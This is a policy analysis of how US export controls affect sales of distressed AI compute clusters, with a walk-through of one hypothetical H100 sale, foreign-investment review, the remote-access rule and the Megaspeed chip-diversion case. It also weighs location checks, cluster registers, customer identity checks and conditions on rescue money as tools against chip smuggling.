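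### One sale, step by step

Suppose lenders have seized 2,000 H100s from a failed neocloud in Texas. An American buyer offers $40 million, and a Malaysian cloud company offers $50 million. A bankruptcy judge can approve either sale but can't waive the export license, so to accept the higher offer the lenders must do the following:

1. Find out who owns the Malaysian company. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises sellers to trace ownership to the people who ultimately benefit. A Chinese parent would make approval much less likely.
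2. Ask who will use the chips. If Chinese companies would get more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 of the 2,000 H100s, the sale needs a license for that reason too. If the buyer can't or won't answer, the law presumes that the lenders know about the forbidden use.
3. Apply for the Malaysian license. Officials will consider how well Malaysia enforces its own export controls and works with the US, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*.
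4. Wait for a decision while the chips lose value.

If the decision takes six months, the American offer might fall to $36 million in the meantime, and the lenders would lose about $2 million in interest on the $40 million they could have had at once. Waiting pays only if

50p + 36(1 − p) − 2 > 40,

where p is the chance of approval. That works out to p above 43%. Many lenders would probably take the lower offer, so licensing can keep chips in the country even when officials never refuse an application.

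If the same cluster were in Malaysia, the lenders' nationality would matter. An American lender could take it over under the exemption for US companies, as long as the department received the required reports. A Japanese bank would probably need a license even if the chips never moved, because a change of user within Malaysia counts as a transfer. It is less clear whether seizing the shares of the company that owns the chips would count as a transfer, since the chips would stay with that company.

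The exemption also favors the largest bidders. According to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, Google or Microsoft can add chips to a Malaysian data center without a license, but a local cloud company can't. If Southeast Asian neoclouds failed, the rule would make hyperscalers more likely to end up with their hardware.

### Foreign buyers of American data centers

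A foreign company that buys a running cluster in Texas and leaves it there doesn't need an export license. But the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments that reviews foreign purchases of US businesses, may examine the deal. The president can block a purchase on the committee's advice, even in a bankruptcy sale. A loan from a foreign lender doesn't usually trigger a review, but it can if the lender takes control of the business after a default.

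A full review takes up to 105 days: 45 for the first stage, 45 for an investigation and 15 for the president's decision. A 105-day wait would cost the lenders to the $1 billion cluster about $30 million. An empty cluster earns nothing to offset that, so a foreign bidder for idle capacity may have to offer a good deal more than an American one. Hutchison Whampoa of Hong Kong withdrew from the Global Crossing sale in 2003 during such a review.

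Someone who buys only the servers usually isn't buying a business, so the committee may have nothing to review. The export rules then matter only if the buyer wants to ship the servers abroad.

### Renting chips without moving them

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could apparently still rent them in other countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centers grew quickly in Southeast Asia to meet that demand. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, the policy researcher Ryan Fedasiuk cites a White House statement that the Chinese lab Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia GB300 servers in Thailand.

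The November rule requires a license when a foreign data center, including one run by an American company, gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. Centers that already exceed the limit must get a license by February 17, 2027 to continue. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops.

Under the limit, a Chinese company could rent up to about 760 H100s from one provider without a license. Running at 40% of top speed, these chips would need more than five years for a near-frontier training run of 5e25 FLOP, but only 19 days for one the size of Covenant-72B. The company could get more chips by renting from several separate data centers, but the links between them would be slow. The limit therefore restricts frontier training much more than the training of smaller models.

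Chips inside the United States seem to fall outside this control, which applies to exports and to transfers within a foreign country. If a bust left clusters in Texas idle, a Chinese company might be able to rent more computing capacity there than in Thailand. The provider could refuse, and sanctions or other rules might still bar particular customers.

The rule may not survive a court challenge. The department had advised that providing computing power as a service wasn't an export, and it had asked Congress for clearer authority through the Remote Access Security Act. That bill has not become law, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The department now claims that an existing rule already covered chips exported for a data center where a Chinese company uses more than half the computing power. Anyone who buys a foreign cluster with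 a large Chinese tenant could therefore face a legal dispute, which is a reason to bid less.

### What is known about smuggling

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. US authorities opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List. Anyone supplying them with goods covered by US rules now needs a license, which officials will normally refuse.

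The rule adding Megaspeed to the U.S. Entity List cites a "significant risk" that the listed companies are or will become involved in diversion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), but it does not find that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, Singapore is conducting its own, and Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Bloomberg reported that the group had imported at least $4.6 billion in Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*, but that figure doesn't show where the chips are now.

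The documents from Shanghai are better evidence of a leak, though they concern very little hardware. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg report, describes loan filings in which Shanghai Shuoyao pledged a rack with 72 Blackwell chips as collateral. A second company's loan documents mention a Blackwell server in the same data center. Sending either machine to China legally would have required a US license. Bloomberg looked up the rack's serial number in a warranty database and traced the rack to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte, which wouldn't name the first buyer.

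The connection to Megaspeed is weaker. Megaspeed's former head, Alice Huang, has links to the data center, and Shuoyao has provided services to the company. But Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted these machines, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia's Blackwell chips found at China data center linked to Alice Huang*. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) quotes Shuoyao describing the relationship as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation."

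The loan was for 96 million yuan (about $14 million), more than twice the normal price of such a rack. Either the bank had other security or restricted chips sell at a large premium in China. If Shuoyao defaulted, the bank could try to sell the rack to another Chinese buyer. That sale would also need a US license, but American officials would have little chance of stopping it.

US officials believe the illegal chip trade is worth billions of dollars. Prosecutors have also charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro with smuggling, in a case that a court has yet to decide. These cases mostly concern new hardware, but used chips could follow the same routes. A court-supervised sale leaves a record of the first buyer, but there may be no record of later buyers if a broker resells the servers in small lots.

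### Location checks built into chips

A chip can help prove where it is by using a secret key to answer a message from a trusted server. Signals take time to travel through fiber, so a fast answer limits how far away the chip can be. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip in Shanghai would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A slow answer proves little, because the network may be busy.

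The Commerce Department's November rule doesn't require location checks, but the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would. These checks might have revealed that the Blackwell rack had left its permitted country, but they can't detect a Chinese company renting chips in Thailand or find a machine that stays offline. Chips already sold would need a software update, which smugglers have a strong incentive not to install.

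Buyers worry that the same feature could let Nvidia or the US government watch their machines or disable them. Operators that keep clusters off the internet for security would have to connect them or arrange inspections. Lenders might welcome location checks, since they want to know where their collateral is.

### Registers of large clusters

Governments could require owners to register every large cluster and report any sale. The November rule takes a small step in this direction by requiring monthly reports from suppliers that use the exemption for US companies in the five countries. Malaysia's trade minister has said data centers there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

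The main advantage of a register over location checks is that it could cover chips already sold. If 5,000 H100s disappeared from one owner's entry without appearing in another's, officials would know which owner to question. Owners could still lie or stay just below the reporting threshold. If the threshold were 12 million TPP, the seller of the 9,600 A100s listed on eBay could avoid it by splitting them into four equal lots.

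Reporting to a register would cost a large data center little, but it would reveal how much capacity a company had and when it was in trouble. If the register were stolen, thieves and foreign spies could also use it. Lenders have less reason to object, because they usually file public notices of their liens.

### Identity checks on customers

Governments have gone furthest with identity checks on data center customers. Under the November rule, foreign data centers are expected to find out whether Chinese companies own or control their customers, directly or indirectly, and exporters must be able to show the results. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their use changes. Anyone who possesses the chips can be liable, so a lender that takes over a foreign cluster also becomes responsible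 for checking its customers.

These checks should catch an openly Chinese tenant and some intermediaries, but they can miss a front company with hidden owners or a customer who later passes a model on. A provider close to bankruptcy may not look hard for either.

Smaller providers would struggle most with the cost, because investigating a customer's owners costs about as much for 800 chips as for 80,000. Customers may also have to reveal who they train models for, which many consider a trade secret. Limiting the license to large rentals avoids putting the same burden on a student who wants eight GPUs for a weekend.

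### Conditions on rescue money

Export rules can exclude buyers but can't give chips to the users a government prefers. Conditions on public rescue money could do both. A government lending to a failing neocloud could forbid foreign resale, require customer checks and reserve a tenth of the machine hours for universities. The CHIPS Act of 2022 set a precedent by barring companies that take its subsidies from greatly expanding advanced chip production in China for ten years.

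No such conditions apply to AI clusters in general. Such conditions would bind the owner rather than the manufacturer, so they would cover chips already sold, but only if the owner took public money. They would not reach a healthy hyperscaler or a company that went bankrupt without public help.

They might also fail in a second bankruptcy, because a court sale can give the buyer the chips free of many of the previous owner's obligations. The government could protect itself with a lien, but earlier lenders would rank ahead of it unless they agreed otherwise. Those lenders would have good reason to refuse: if a ban on foreign resale removed a $550 million bidder and left one at $500 million, they would lose $50 million. The government could compensate them, but it would then be spending public money to keep the cluster in the country, on top of the rescue.
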